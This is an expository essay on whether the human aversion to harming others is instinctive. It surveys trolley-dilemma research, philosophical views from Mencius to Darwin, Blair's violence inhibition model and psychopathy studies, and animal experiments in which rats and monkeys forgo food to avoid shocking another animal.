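# Moral intuition as instinct: where the aversion to harming others comes from

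## What counts as an aversion to harming, and what would make it an instinct

Most people find it unpleasant to hurt someone, or even to think of doing it, and this aversion to harming makes them less likely to do it. Philosophers have argued for more than two thousand years about whether humans have it by nature. Psychologists took up the question much later, and since about 2000 they have largely used imaginary cases, two of them now standard, in which killing one person would save several.

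In the switch case, a runaway boxcar is heading for five people. A man can flip a switch to send it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, the boxcar is again heading for five people, but the man is on a bridge over the track, next to a stranger large enough to slow the boxcar. If he pushes the stranger off, the stranger dies and the five live.

In both cases one person dies and five are saved, but people answer them differently. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries by 70,000 participants*, put both cases to visitors to a website. Averaged over the countries, 81% chose to flip the switch and 51% chose to push. In every country, more people chose to flip the switch than to push. The visitors were not representative of humanity. Of the roughly 20,000 who filled in a survey about themselves,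 three quarters were men and three quarters were under 32. The direction of the gap is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages, especially since earlier researchers had already found it in at least 30 countries. Two differences between the cases might explain the gap. The stranger's death is the means of saving the five, whereas the death on the side track is a side effect, and pushing takes bodily force.

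Psychologists borrow two terms from moral philosophy to label the answers. A deontological judgement is that one must not harm one person to save more, and a utilitarian judgement is that one should. In philosophy the terms refer to theories. Roughly, utilitarians hold that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being overall, and deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would do more good. Psychologists label only the answer, so someone who would push because she has counted the lives and someone who would push because strangers' deaths don't much bother him both make a utilitarian judgement. The same person can also make both kinds of judgement, since most of the website's visitors would flip the switch and about half would refuse to push.

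### Distress, reluctance and judgement

The visitors answered a question about what a man in a drawing should do, which is quite different from feeling bad about hurting someone. Writers on harm often fail to distinguish three things that can occur separately. The first is distress at another's pain, which researchers call outcome aversion when the person minds the victim's suffering, whatever its cause. The second is action aversion, a reluctance to perform a harmful sort of act, which can arise even when no harm will follow. The third is the judgement that harming is wrong, which a person may reach with or without any feeling.

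Distress at another's pain, reluctance to cause harm, and the judgement that an act is wrong can each occur without the others. A father who holds his daughter still for a vaccination winces when she cries, but he doesn't think the injection is wrong or want the nurse to stop. In the 1720s Francis Hutcheson, an Irish-born philosopher of the Scottish Enlightenment, described a religious persecutor who pities his victims enough to be uneasy but carries on because he believes he is doing right. A nursing student may hesitate the first time she has to push a needle into a rubber training arm, though the arm feels nothing and she knows that nobody would blame her. A reader who learns that a long-dead accountant emptied a pension fund will say that it was wrong, perhaps without feeling any distress, and has no act ahead to be reluctant about.

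Hutcheson also saw that a person can overcome his reluctance to do something and still judge it wrong. A man who is offered enough money may cheat an orphan, but the money won't make him approve of it, just as a doctor's advice doesn't make a foul medicine taste good.

So the footbridge answers are evidence about judgement, and inferring aversion from them takes a further step. Some people who refused to push may have been calmly following a rule they learned at school, while some who chose to push may have felt sick about it.

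### What "instinct" and "innate" can mean

"Instinct" is a slightly dated word for an innate psychological trait, and neither term has ever had an agreed definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) shows. In 1908 the psychologist William McDougall defined an instinct as an inherited disposition to notice objects of a certain class, feel a particular emotion on noticing them, and have an impulse to act in a particular way. An aversion to harming roughly fits this definition: the object is a suffering person, the emotion is distress, and the impulse is to hold back.

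In 1919 the psychologist Knight Dunlap complained that his colleagues grouped behaviours by their results and then treated each group as a natural unit. His examples included "the moral instinct" and the instinct of pugnacity, from which one writer had concluded that war would always be necessary. The biologist Patrick Bateson later counted six meanings of "innate", and he and the philosopher Matteo Mameli went on to collect twenty-six candidate definitions, of which they thought eight had no obvious defect. Four senses matter most for harm aversion, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

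By one definition, a trait is innate if it is present without learning. The classic test is the deprivation experiment, in which researchers might raise a songbird that never hears its own species and see what it sings the following spring. Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen, founders of ethology (the biological study of animal behaviour), relied on such experiments, and Lorenz also wrote about inhibitions against killing in well-armed animals. In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that the experiment shows only that what was withheld is unnecessary for the trait to develop, and Tinbergen came to agree. The isolated bird has still had food, warmth and the sound of its own voice.

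Researchers cannot raise a child without other people to find out whether she minds hurting them, so they rely on an argument from the "poverty of the stimulus", which the linguist Noam Chomsky made famous for grammar. According to the lecture notes *Origins of Moral Psychology*, the argument is that children acquire some ability but lack crucial evidence they would need to learn it from data alone, so they must learn it with innate priming, the only alternative. For harm aversion, the claim that the evidence is missing is doubtful, because toddlers hit and get hit, and the adults around them usually make a fuss about it. Even in linguistics the argument has little support. A 2002 review found no good supporting example, and the notes list one since.

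"Innate" can also mean reliably developed, so that nearly everyone has the trait despite very different upbringings. The obvious evidence is agreement between cultures, such as Awad and colleagues found. But people everywhere may learn the same thing from similar experiences, as they learn that fire burns. The responses also varied a good deal between countries. More people chose to sacrifice the one in countries where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones (the correlation was 0.67 for the switch and 0.64 for the footbridge). Awad and colleagues suggest that this is because people trust those who refuse the sacrifice more, and a reputation for being untrustworthy does more harm where friends are hard to replace. The ordering of the cases might then reflect something basic in human thinking, while the overall willingness to sacrifice depends on where one lives.

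In a third sense, an instinct is a mechanism specialised for one task. The philosopher Fiona Cowie argues that much of the dispute about innateness is about whether the mind has special-purpose learning mechanisms or only general ones. A child might hold back from hitting because of a mechanism that responds specifically to other people's suffering, or because of the same general learning from reward and punishment that keeps her away from the stove. The case for a special mechanism would be stronger if some people lacked the aversion while their other emotional learning was intact, or if children learned not to hit faster than they learned other rules that adults enforce just as firmly.

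The loosest sense of "instinct", and I think the most useful, is a trait that is roughly organised before the relevant experience, though experience may later change it. Evidence would include reactions that appear before a child has had much chance to learn them, and learning in which children pick up some lessons at once and others hardly at all. An instinct in this sense need not be fixed. Water fleas have an evolved ability to grow defensive armour, but an individual flea grows it only if it detects traces of predators while it develops.

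The innate part may also be much more general than an aversion to harming. Kelly and Stich, in *Two Theories About the Cognitive Architecture Underlying Morality*, discuss a theory on which people have innate mechanisms for acquiring norms from their community. Someone with only these mechanisms would learn a rule about hats as readily as a rule about hitting.

People easily confuse the different senses of "innate." Paul Griffiths and colleagues gave people descriptions of birdsong and varied whether the song was unaffected by upbringing, typical of the species, or useful to the bird. Each feature alone made people more likely to call the song innate, though usefulness had the smallest effect. When Joshua Knobe and Richard Samuels gave the same questionnaire to a fairly small sample of scientists, the answers were much the same. So readers will tend to take a finding that people everywhere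 balk at pushing the stranger as showing that nobody could learn to do otherwise, which doesn't follow.

### How the reaction works and why it evolved

If harm aversion evolved by natural selection, that would explain why humans have it but not what goes on in a person who feels it. In *The Descent of Man*, Darwin compared social feelings to hunger. Hunger and the pleasure of eating presumably arose because they got animals to eat, and he thought that discomfort at being alone and comfort in company arose in the same way, in animals that benefited from living together.

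A hungry woman wants soup without thinking about her survival or her genes. Likewise, flinching from hurting a companion may have spread because it benefited those who flinched or their groups, while the person who flinches may care only about the companion. The evolutionary benefit therefore doesn't mean the kindness is secretly selfish, and researchers can't infer that benefit from the feeling. To learn how the aversion works, they have to vary what people see, do and learn, whereas claims about why it evolved depend on comparing species and working out who would have left more offspring.

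### From Mencius to Haidt

The best-known early argument that people have such a reaction by nature comes from Mencius, a Confucian philosopher of the fourth century BCE. He wrote that anyone who suddenly saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion. He ruled out three other explanations: a wish to please the child's parents, a wish for a good name, and dislike of the sound of the child's cries. Ruling out the last was the shrewdest step, because someone who only dislikes the noise can behave the same way as someone who fears for the child.

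Mencius called compassion a "sprout", present in everyone but patchy until a person cultivates it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mencius* explains. In one of his dialogues a king spares an ox on its way to slaughter because it looks frightened, yet he goes on crushing his subjects with wars and taxes. Mencius and his contemporaries used a thing's "nature" to mean what it develops in a healthy environment, so compassion could be natural even if a bad upbringing left many people without it. This sense of "natural" is close to "organised in advance of experience", and a few cruel people would not easily refute a claim that compassion is natural in either sense.

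Hutcheson was arguing against moralists who traced all approval to self-interest. If they were right, he said, we would take a blow from a neighbour as calmly as equal damage from a falling roof tile. We don't, so he concluded that people have a moral sense, a power of the mind to receive perceptions of good and evil in actions independently of the will. He did not think such a sense needed innate ideas, a point he made about the sense of beauty, which he said presupposes them no more than sight or hearing does. He also thought that shrieks and groans, which all nations understand, serve to bring others to help and sometimes make an attacker relent.

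David Hume drew the conclusion about reason. Haidt (2001), in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail*, sets out his argument. Reason can tell us that an action will kill many innocent people, but unless we care about those people it cannot advise us against the action. (The same Hume is the source of the warning about passing from "is" to "ought".)

Darwin then tried to explain where the caring came from. He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once its intellect had developed far enough. Its instincts would make it enjoy company and feel some sympathy. With a good memory, it would look back on times when a brief desire had overridden its lasting social instinct and feel dissatisfied. Language would let the group express its opinion, and habit would strengthen all these tendencies. In an 1871 footnote, which *Darwin Against Utilitarians* (2009)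 reprints, he disagreed with John Stuart Mill's belief that each person acquires the moral feelings. Darwin thought this "extremely improbable" on the theory of evolution.

But Darwin thought a conscience need not forbid harm. If people had grown up in the same conditions as hive-bees, he argued, unmarried women would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. They would have a sense of right and wrong without an aversion to killing. Darwin also knew that animals' sympathy does not extend beyond their own community, and that a herd will sometimes gore a wounded member to death.

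Psychologists in the second half of the twentieth century mostly studied moral reasoning, following Lawrence Kohlberg, who interviewed children about dilemmas and traced how their reasons grew more sophisticated. In 2001 Haidt proposed instead a social intuitionist model, in which an intuition causes the moral judgement and reasoning usually comes afterwards, to defend it. He defined a moral intuition as a moral judgement, with a feeling of good or bad attached, that appears suddenly in consciousness without any awareness of having searched, weighed evidence or inferred. Moral reasoning, by contrast, is conscious and effortful. The reasons a person gives can affect other people, mainly by triggering intuitions in them, and simply learning that a friend has judged something wrong can do the same. Haidt thought that people could override an intuition by reasoning, or find a new one by imagining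 themselves in someone else's place, but that both were uncommon.

His evidence came largely from people's reactions to offensive acts that hurt nobody. He and two colleagues had asked Americans and Brazilians about acts such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most participants said no one was harmed but still usually called the acts wrong. How much it would bother them to watch the act predicted their verdicts better than what they said about harm. In a related study, people who ran out of reasons would laugh or stutter but keep their verdict.

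This is decent evidence that people can keep a judgement after losing their reasons for it. It is weaker evidence about harming, because Haidt and his colleagues wrote the stories to have no victim, and a taboo on eating dogs may well work differently from a reluctance to push someone off a bridge. Haidt offered the model as a plausible alternative to the reasoning view, not as an established fact. He also meant it only to describe how people judge, and noted that following moral intuitions can have disastrous results in public policy.

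## How another's distress can stop an attack: the violence inhibition model

Haidt's stories had no victims, so they couldn't show how a victim's suffering affects the person who causes it. In the 1990s the psychologist R. J. R. Blair proposed an answer, the violence inhibition model. He started from an observation Lorenz had helped make famous, that a social animal will often stop attacking when its opponent signals submission. Blair suggested that distress cues, such as a cry or a fearful face, trigger a similar mechanism in humans. He thought children needed this mechanism to learn that hurting someone is different from merely breaking a rule.

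### From a cry to a moral judgement

Suppose three-year-old Tom hits his sister to get her toy truck. She cries, and he draws back. On Blair's account, the sound of crying is unpleasant to Tom from the start and interrupts what he is doing, so nobody had to teach him to draw back.

Tom will hit other children, and most of them will cry too, so he will come to link hitting with crying. This is ordinary conditioning, as when a rat that hears a tone before every electric shock learns to freeze at the tone. Tom can also learn the link by watching one child hit another. Eventually even the thought of hitting is unpleasant, and he is less likely to do it. By then he may hold back even from a hit that would hurt nobody. Cushman and colleagues (2012) therefore credit Blair, in *Simulating Murder*, with a mechanism that makes harmful acts themselves aversive, and not only their outcomes.

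The last step is to explain how children tell moral rules from conventional ones. If Tom's teacher announces that children may wear pyjamas to class, pyjamas become acceptable, since the only thing wrong with them was that she had forbidden them. If she announces that children may hit each other, the ones who get hit will still cry, and Tom will still dislike the thought of hitting. So he will say that hitting is wrong even if the teacher allows it. Children usually draw this moral/conventional distinction from a little over the age of three.

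A parent's smack would also make hitting unpleasant, but Blair argues in *Understanding the development of the psychopathic individual* that it teaches the child less well than the victim's distress does. Smacks seldom follow the offence immediately, and they require someone who is present and willing to smack. The parent is the best predictor of the pain, so the child learns to fear the parent. The victim's distress follows the blow immediately, whether or not an adult is watching. Blair adds that parents who encourage empathy tend to have children who behave less antisocially, but that this doesn't hold for children with the emotional deficits of psychopathy.

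Only the reaction to distress needs to be innate in this model. Tom is not born with the idea that hitting is wrong. If he grew up among people who sobbed whenever anyone tickled them, he would presumably come to think tickling wrong. Harm aversion is therefore an instinct only in a loose sense, since experience determines which acts a person becomes averse to.

Earlier psychologists thought that children work out the moral/conventional distinction by abstract reasoning. Blair objected that children with autism make the distinction despite marked difficulties with planning and self-control, while psychopathic adults have trouble with it even though their abstract reasoning seems intact. His evidence about psychopathic adults came from offenders.

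### Tests on psychopathic offenders

Psychopathy is a disorder in which people feel little guilt, empathy or attachment and behave impulsively and antisocially. Researchers who work with prisoners usually measure it with the Psychopathy Checklist, which an assessor scores from an interview and the prisoner's records. Several psychiatric conditions make people more likely to lash out when provoked. Psychopathy does too, but it also makes them more likely to use violence to get something, as a mugger does, which is what one would expect if their victims' distress doesn't stop them.

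In the 1995 study, Blair told short stories about children to ten psychopathic offenders and ten other offenders. In some stories a child did harm, for instance by hitting another child. In others a child broke a convention, as when a boy wore a dress to school. Blair asked whether the act was acceptable, how bad it was and why, and whether it would still be wrong if the teacher had allowed it. The other offenders distinguished harmful acts from breaches of convention. The psychopathic offenders mostly did not, and they were less likely to mention the victim's welfare when they explained what was wrong.

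This fits the model, except that the psychopathic men erred in an unexpected direction. They tended to say that none of the acts would be acceptable even if a teacher allowed them, whereas someone who sees hitting as just another broken rule should accept it once a teacher allows it. Blair's explanation was that they wanted to look reformed because they hoped for release. Levy (2013) notes in *Psychopaths and blame* that people who think every rule is a moral one could give the same answers. Blair later tested children with psychopathic tendencies, who also blurred the distinction but tended to call most of the acts permissible, perhaps because they had less to gain by sounding strict. The 1995 study had only ten men in each group and used questions designed for children, so its result is weak evidence about what psychopathic people understand.

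Blair and three colleagues tested the model's first step more directly in 1997. They showed 18 psychopathic and 18 other prisoners slides of people in distress, threatening things or neutral things. They measured how well the men's skin conducted electricity, which rises when people sweat slightly from arousal. The psychopathic men reacted less than the others to the distress slides, but the groups did not differ in their reactions to the threatening or neutral ones.

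This is better evidence for the model than the stories are, because the weakness was specific to distress and because a skin response is hard to fake, even for a prisoner who wants to impress a parole board. But skin conductance measures only how aroused someone is, and the arousal could come from excitement as well as pity. The prisoners were also adults, so the study can't show that a weak response in childhood came first and stunted their moral learning. Findings with children help a little, since those with psychopathic tendencies are worse than other children at recognising sad and fearful faces.

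### The amygdala and the expected outcome

By the early 2000s Blair was less inclined to see the mechanism as a separate brake on violence. In *Applying a cognitive neuroscience perspective to the disorder of psychopathy*, Blair (2005) compared the violence inhibition model with three rivals, including one that traced psychopathy to a lack of fear, and set out the broader integrated emotion systems model.

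A broader account was needed because psychopathic people's difficulties go beyond responding to others' distress. They are slow to learn that a stimulus predicts something unpleasant. When they wait for an electric shock during a countdown, they sweat less than other offenders and start sweating later. They are also bad at learning to avoid things that get them punished. A mechanism that responded only to cries and frightened faces could break down completely without causing these other problems.

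*The amygdala and ventromedial prefrontal cortex in morality and psychopathy* (Blair, 2007) sets out the later version of the model, in which the learning takes place in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe. The amygdala links things and actions with the rewards or punishments that go with them, and a victim's fear or sadness acts as a punishment. When Tom later thinks of hitting someone, the amygdala signals the outcome he has learned to expect to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. This region represents the outcome as good or bad, and other systems use that information to choose what to do. Blair argues that in psychopathy the amygdala learns too little from the victim's distress and the prefrontal region uses the amygdala's signals poorly, so the person has little to deter them from hurting someone when there is something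 to gain.

Brain scans offer some support. In people with psychopathy, the amygdala and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex are both less active than usual during conditioning with unpleasant stimuli. But Blair points out that the prefrontal region might be healthy and receive a weaker signal from the amygdala, and that scans of this kind can't show whether this is so. He also denies that psychopathy is just a damaged amygdala, because some abilities that depend on the amygdala, such as judging people's states of mind from their eyes, are intact.

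The change weakens the case for a mechanism specialised for harm. After the 1997 study, psychopathic offenders seemed to lack the aversion but to have otherwise normal emotional learning. Their trouble learning from electric shocks suggests otherwise. On the later account, Tom learns not to hit much as he learns not to touch the stove. It is still special, and presumably unlearned, that another person's misery acts as a punishment.

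Genes seem to affect how strongly people respond to another's distress. Blair cites a study of about 3,500 pairs of twins in which genetic differences accounted for 67% of the variation in callous and unemotional traits at age seven. He also doubts that childhood abuse is a basic cause of psychopathy, since abuse tends to make the amygdala more reactive to threats, not less. But the twin study addresses why some children are more callous than others, so it doesn't show that the ordinary child's response to crying is unlearned.

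### Whether psychopathic people know right from wrong

In *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012), Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove the temptation for prisoners to look reformed. They gave 109 prisoners a list of acts, told them that half were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to pick out which, so they could no longer make a good impression by condemning everything. Their total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did.

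Levy replies that Aharoni and his colleagues in effect asked the men what most people think when they changed the instructions, whereas Blair had asked what the men themselves thought. An atheist who knows a little about a religion can say which foods it forbids without believing that anyone should avoid them. The new instructions also made the task easier by revealing how many acts belonged in each group. To support his reading, Levy notes that intelligence explained 54% of the variance in the men's answers, and that men who scored high on the emotional part of the checklist, which covers such things as shallow feeling and lack of remorse, did worse.

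If Levy is right, the 2012 study shows that psychopathic offenders can learn which acts other people consider morally wrong, and leaves open whether they agree. But the 2012 study also removes much of the support that the 1995 study gave the model, because we can't tell how much of the 1995 result came from men trying to please.

Another possibility is that psychopathic people make the same moral judgements as everyone else but don't care about them. Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser argued for this in 2010 after giving sacrificial dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 men with no convictions. All three groups thought it worse to harm someone at close quarters, such as by pushing them, than at a distance, such as by flipping a switch. The psychopathic men were not significantly more likely than the others to approve of sacrificing people. But with only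 14 of them, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference, and they were the group most willing to approve in 8 of the 11 close-quarters dilemmas where the harm would benefit others.

Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2016), in *Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass*, pooled 23 studies with 4,376 participants. People with more psychopathic traits were slightly more willing to sacrifice one person to save several. The correlation was 0.16, so psychopathy accounted for under 3% of the variation in answers. They also did slightly worse on tests of moral reasoning in Kohlberg's tradition, but that correlation, 0.10, was not statistically significant. Both figures may be too high, because the average correlation across the two kinds of test was 0.18 in published studies and 0.03 in unpublished ones.

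These results rule out a moral deficit so severe that it would show up on any test, but they bear on Blair's model only indirectly. Marshall and her colleagues did not pool studies of the moral/conventional distinction, and someone may approve of pushing the stranger because it saves more lives. The link with psychopathy was also no stronger for close-quarters harm (0.06) than for harm at a distance (0.09), which is more awkward for Blair. If psychopathic people lack an aversion to hurting others, we would expect the link to be strongest where the act is most like an attack. This comparison is rough, because few of the studies reported the two kinds of harm separately.

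Some of the conflicting results may come from treating psychopathy as a single trait. *Rational, emotional, or both* (2021), a study of 60 male offenders, found that parts of the psychopathy checklist were related to moral decisions in opposite directions. These relationships would partly cancel out in a total score, so two samples with the same average score could give different results.

Psychopathic people do seem to attach less importance to harm when asked about it in general terms. In the same meta-analysis, people with more psychopathic traits rated harm as less relevant to right and wrong (r = -0.26). Gay, Vitacco and colleagues, in *Relations among psychopathy, moral competence, and moral intuitions*, found the same in students and members of the public. They also found less concern for fairness, but no deficit in moral judgement. The meta-analysis had already included their samples,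 so this isn't independent confirmation.

*Beyond Trolleyology* (2024), a review of research on dilemmas, describes a more direct test of the idea that psychopathic people know right from wrong but don't care. Researchers asked American online workers either whether they themselves found an act acceptable or whether society would. Psychopathic traits seemed to affect answers to both questions, so people who scored high on them differed somewhat in their view of society's standards as well as in their own standards.

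### Frightening someone without hurting him

Almost all of these studies were about physical harm. Blair's model is about distress, and either can occur without the other. Cardinale and Marsh (2015) separated the two in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*. In one of their stories, a stranger in a park laughs at you, and you throw a rock at him as hard as you can. In the four versions of the story, you either knock him out or miss on purpose, and he either sees the rock coming and cries out or has his back turned and notices nothing.

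Cardinale and Marsh tested 39 people and then another 51, and split each group at its median psychopathy score. Both halves thought it worse to hit a stranger than to miss him. The low scorers also thought it worse to miss him but frighten him than to miss him without his noticing. The high scorers' ratings of the two misses did not differ significantly, although they judged the frightened man to be just as frightened as the low scorers did. In an earlier experiment with 40 people, those with more psychopathic traits were more accepting of saying frightening things such as "You better watch your back", but their traits did not predict how much they cared about harm on a standard questionnaire. Cardinale and Marsh also quote a sex offender who said of fear, "I've been frightened myself, and it wasn't unpleasant."

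This is about what Blair should expect, and it may explain why so many studies of physical harm found little. But the evidence is fragile. The participants were students and other local people whom the researchers did not choose for psychopathy, and about three quarters of those in the two rock-throwing experiments were women. The difference between the halves was clear in the first of those experiments but fell just short of significance in the second (p = 0.052). It also depended on splitting the groups. After correcting for high scorers' greater leniency overall, Cardinale and Marsh found no steady relation between people's scores and how acceptable they found frightening someone.

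### Bad and wrong

The philosopher Shaun Nichols argued in his 2004 book *Sentimental Rules* that Blair's model would not explain moral judgement even if all the experiments had supported it. It explains why people find suffering bad, but many bad things are not wrong. The victims of an earthquake cry as pitifully as the victims of an assault, but nobody thinks that the earthquake did wrong.

Blair could answer that Tom's aversion is to acts as well as to suffering, so it applies to hitting but not to earthquakes. But many acts that regularly make people cry are not wrong either. A nurse who hears toddlers cry all day as she vaccinates them may come to dislike giving injections without ever concluding that she shouldn't.

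The fact that Tom would still condemn hitting if the teacher allowed it doesn't show that he is making a moral judgement either. Levy points out that this kind of independence from authority is common outside morality, because whether most concepts apply depends on facts that no one can change by announcement. A teacher can't make a wet coat dry or a punch painless by saying so. So a child who thought only that hitting is nasty would have a reason to say that it stays nasty whatever the teacher allows, and a psychologist might well record this as a moral judgement.

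Blair largely concedes the point. At the end of his 2007 account, citing Nichols, he accepts that his model shows how someone might consider an act bad and to be avoided, but leaves out what else is needed to consider it immoral. Elsewhere he has argued that much moral reasoning also requires working out what other people think and intend. That would help to distinguish the nurse from the bully, though someone can judge that a person meant to cause pain without judging that he did wrong.

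Nichols proposed that people also have a set of rules against harming, and that their emotional reactions give these rules a force that rules about clothing lack. Someone who had learned the rules but felt little emotion would classify wrongs much as other people do without being much moved by them, which is roughly how Aharoni's prisoners and Cima's offenders behaved. This would also explain the rock-throwing results. Cardinale and Marsh expected their high scorers to condemn physical harm because everybody learns that hurting people is forbidden. Far fewer people learn a rule against throwing rocks that are meant to miss, so objecting to it probably requires caring that the stranger was afraid.

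## What rats and people give up to avoid hurting another

One way to measure how much someone minds another's pain is to see what they will give up to prevent it. Saying that a stranger's fear matters requires no sacrifice. But if a woman has to give up money to save a stranger from an electric shock, the most she will give up is a rough measure of how much she minds. The method also works on animals, because they will work for food and don't have to answer questions.

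### Bar-pressing rats and hungry monkeys

Church (1959), in *Emotional reactions of rats to the pain of others*, had rats press a bar for food while another rat nearby received electric shocks. At first they pressed less when the other rat reacted to the pain, but they soon got used to it. Church then gave some rats six one-second shocks of their own, each right after the other rat had received shocks for 30 seconds. These rats then pressed much less when the other rat was in pain. The effect slowly faded but was still there ten days later. Rats whose own shocks had come at unrelated times slowed down less, and rats that had received no shocks did not slow down in this way.

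Church took the slowing as a sign of anxiety. A rat that has learned to expect a shock to its own feet right after another rat squeals has good reason to be nervous when it hears squealing. The other rat's shocks did not depend on the bar, so stopping did nothing to help it. Church therefore showed that one rat's pain can upset another, but not that a rat will give anything up to prevent it. Watanabe and Ono (1986) got a similar result with pigeons. Every bird worked less for food while its neighbour was reacting to shocks, and the effect shrank with repetition.

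In 1964 the psychiatrist Jules Masserman and his colleagues let hungry rhesus monkeys get food by pulling either of two chains, one of which gave twice as much as the other. Once a monkey had learned this, pulling the chain that gave more also shocked a second monkey in full view. About two thirds of the monkeys switched to the chain that gave less food. Of the rest, one stopped pulling either chain for five days and another for twelve.

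According to SHiPS's *The Evolution of Morality*, a teaching resource on the history of science, monkeys were more likely to go hungry rather than shock another monkey if they had received shocks themselves. They did not favour victims of higher rank. They did slightly more for cagemates, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. They held back even when they could see the victim but not hear it, so a dislike of the noise can't explain their behaviour, though a dislike of the sight could.

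### Two levers

The most thorough experiment of this kind on rats is much more recent. In *Harm to Others Acts as a Negative Reinforcer in Rats* (2020), Hernandez-Lallement, Attah and colleagues put one rat, the actor, in a box with two levers. A second rat, the victim, sat behind a clear wall with holes. Either lever gave the actor one sugar pellet, but one took about twice as much force to press. A day earlier, the actor had received four foot shocks in the victim's half of the box.

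On the first test day, neither lever hurt the victim, and the researchers noted which one the actor preferred. On the next three days, pressing the preferred lever also gave the victim a one-second shock. Every session began with four trials that offered only one lever at a time, so that the actor learned what each lever did, followed by 20 free choices.

The actors shifted their presses away from the lever that shocked the victim. Some shift was likely even without the shocks, because the researchers always assigned the shock to the lever an actor already preferred, and a strong preference on one day tends to be weaker on the next. They therefore ran the same sessions with 14 rats whose levers never delivered a shock, and these rats showed no comparable shift.

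For another eight actors, the victim's shocks did not depend on which lever the actor pressed. Each victim got the same sequence of shocks as the victim of one of the rats that had switched most, but a few seconds after the actor had left the food tray. These victims froze and called about as much as the others, yet their actors did not change levers. So a neighbour's suffering made actors switch only if their own choice of lever caused it.

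The rats varied widely around this average. Of the 24 actors whose lever shocked a victim, nine switched away from it more than chance would plausibly produce, cutting their use of it by 25% to 80%. Chance alone would have produced about one such rat. Most of the others carried on much as before, though they were able to change their habits. Once the shocks had stopped and the researchers put three pellets on the less popular lever, these rats moved to it as readily as the nine did. A few rats went further and at times pressed neither lever, like Masserman's fasting monkeys. One of them skipped 32 of its 60 free choices.

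After the first shocks they caused, the nine switchers were slower to fetch the pellet and left the tray sooner than the other rats. How loudly the victim squeaked, or how long it froze, did not predict whether its actor would switch.

Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues then tested new groups of rats with two levers that were equally easy to press. The lever that shocked the victim delivered more food. Three of seven rats switched levers when this meant getting one pellet instead of two, but none of eleven switched when it meant getting one instead of three. The groups were small, and how much food a rat will give up presumably depends on how hungry it is. The researchers had fed the rats two thirds of their daily ration two hours before each session because they worried that hunger would hide the effect. The first experiment is a poorer guide to how much rats will give up, because about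 a quarter of the actors had initially preferred the stiffer lever and saved effort by switching.

Three further groups show what the effect depends on. Fourteen actors that had never been shocked did not switch levers as a group, although two did individually. This fits what Church and Masserman saw, but the difference from the shocked rats was clear only in the first session, and the researchers advise caution about it. Twelve actors with unfamiliar victims still moved away from the harmful lever on average, so the effect is not confined to cagemates. After several hundred extra training trials, 21 rats had formed a habit of pressing one lever more than 80% of the time, and the victim's pain did not make them switch as a group.

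Charron, Talbot and Plamondon (2025), in *Exploring rodent prosociality*, describe a later version by Hess and colleagues, which they count as a replication. Pressing one lever gave a rat food and shocked its neighbour, while pressing the other did neither, so a rat that spared its neighbour got no food. Females delivered more shocks for food than males did. Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues had found no difference between the sexes, but they had offered food on both levers, and a difference might appear only when sparing the other rat means giving up all the food. Charron and colleagues think the method needs more replication.

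### Cells that respond to a rat's own pain and another's

To find out what in the brain makes a rat switch levers, Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues studied the anterior cingulate cortex, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that is active both when people are in pain and when they watch someone else in pain. They injected 11 rats with muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences nerve cells, and 12 with salt water. The salt-water rats switched away from the lever that shocked the victim, while the muscimol rats kept pressing it.

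The drug did not seem to make the rats generally sluggish or inattentive, since they fetched their pellets as fast as the others and spent as much time near the dividing wall. It is less clear whether the drug made them worse at switching levers. Only 13 rats took the test in which the less preferred lever gave more food, too few to rule out a small effect. The drug was active in every session, including the one before the shocks began, so the experiment can't show whether the region is needed to react to the victim, to learn which lever hurts it, or to act on that knowledge.

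Some of the same researchers had already recorded from single cells in this region. In *Emotional Mirror Neurons in the Rat's Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Carrillo, Han and colleagues (2019) recorded while a rat watched another receive shocks, while a laser painfully heated its own paw or tail, and while it heard a tone it had learned to fear. They could follow 84 cells through all three situations, and 59 of them responded to the other rat's shocks. Among those 59 cells, 28 also responded to the rat's own pain and 14 to the tone, but only three responded to both.

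Far fewer of these cells responded to both the laser and the tone than we would expect if they responded to anything alarming. Carrillo and colleagues also trained a computer program to estimate the strength of the other rat's shock from the cells' activity. Without further training, the program could estimate the laser's intensity from the same cells. So the cells seem to respond to another rat's pain in something like the way they respond to the rat's own. When the researchers silenced the region, rats froze less while watching another rat being shocked but just as much on hearing the tone.

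This would explain how another animal's misery can act as a punishment, which Blair's model of moral learning assumes. But Carrillo and colleagues had shocked all of the rats a few weeks earlier, so the response may have been learned. Rats that have never felt a shock do not freeze much when they see another get one, so they may need to be shocked themselves to learn what the squeals and jumps mean. The tone may also have been less arousing than the laser, and Carrillo and colleagues accept that the difference in arousal, not the difference between fear and pain, could explain why different cells responded.

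### Concern or discomfort

Psychologists began to argue in the 1960s about whether such animals care about the victim. Rice (1962) hoisted a rat into the air in a harness, where it squealed and wriggled, and found that other rats would press a bar to lower it. They pressed more than rats that faced a hanging block of plastic foam. The paper's title put "altruism" in quotation marks, and within a year Lavery and Foley asked whether the behavior was altruism or arousal. They found that rats pressed a bar to switch off white noise at least as readily as to switch off recorded squeals. In another experiment that decade, rats could end a companion's shocks by pressing a bar, but they showed clear signs of fear and didn't press it. They did the same when they heard only a recording of squeaks.

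Hernandez-Lallement and colleagues say their results don't show altruism. An actor might switch levers because it finds the victim's squeals unpleasant, or because they remind it of its own shocks and it fears more of them. Rats will also switch levers to avoid bright lights and loud noises, so switching doesn't require concern for another rat. The effect was weak in rats that had never received shocks, which fits a self-interested motive well, but would also fit if rats cannot sympathise with a pain they have never felt.

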